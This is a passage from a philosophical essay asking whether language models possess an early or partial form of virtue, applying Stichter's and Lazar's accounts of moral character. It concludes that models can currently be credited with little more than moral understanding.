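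On the other reading, models have an early or partial form of virtue, as a six-year-old does. This requires that virtue come in degrees and have parts that a learner can acquire before the rest, which Stichter accepts and the Stoics denied. It also requires that more learning could supply the missing parts. We know from long experience that children usually come to care, partly by doing what caring people do. We have no such experience with models. If an adult had talked beautifully about kindness since he was six but still seldom acted on it, we would not consider him a late developer.

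Lazar's account of moral character makes the second reading easier to test, because it mentions neither motive nor feeling. It requires enough understanding to know right from wrong, dispositions to act that fit that understanding well enough, and a moral outlook coherent enough for both to hold in unfamiliar situations. He is confident that models meet the first requirement in single cases, and he suspects that no fundamental obstacle keeps them from meeting the others. *Blind Refusal* and *Incoherent Values?*, both from his lab, are evidence that models do not yet meet the second or third. So even someone who accepts his account, and sets aside Aristotle's requirement that a virtuous act be chosen for its own sake, could at present credit models with little more than moral understanding, the part of character that a person can show by talking.
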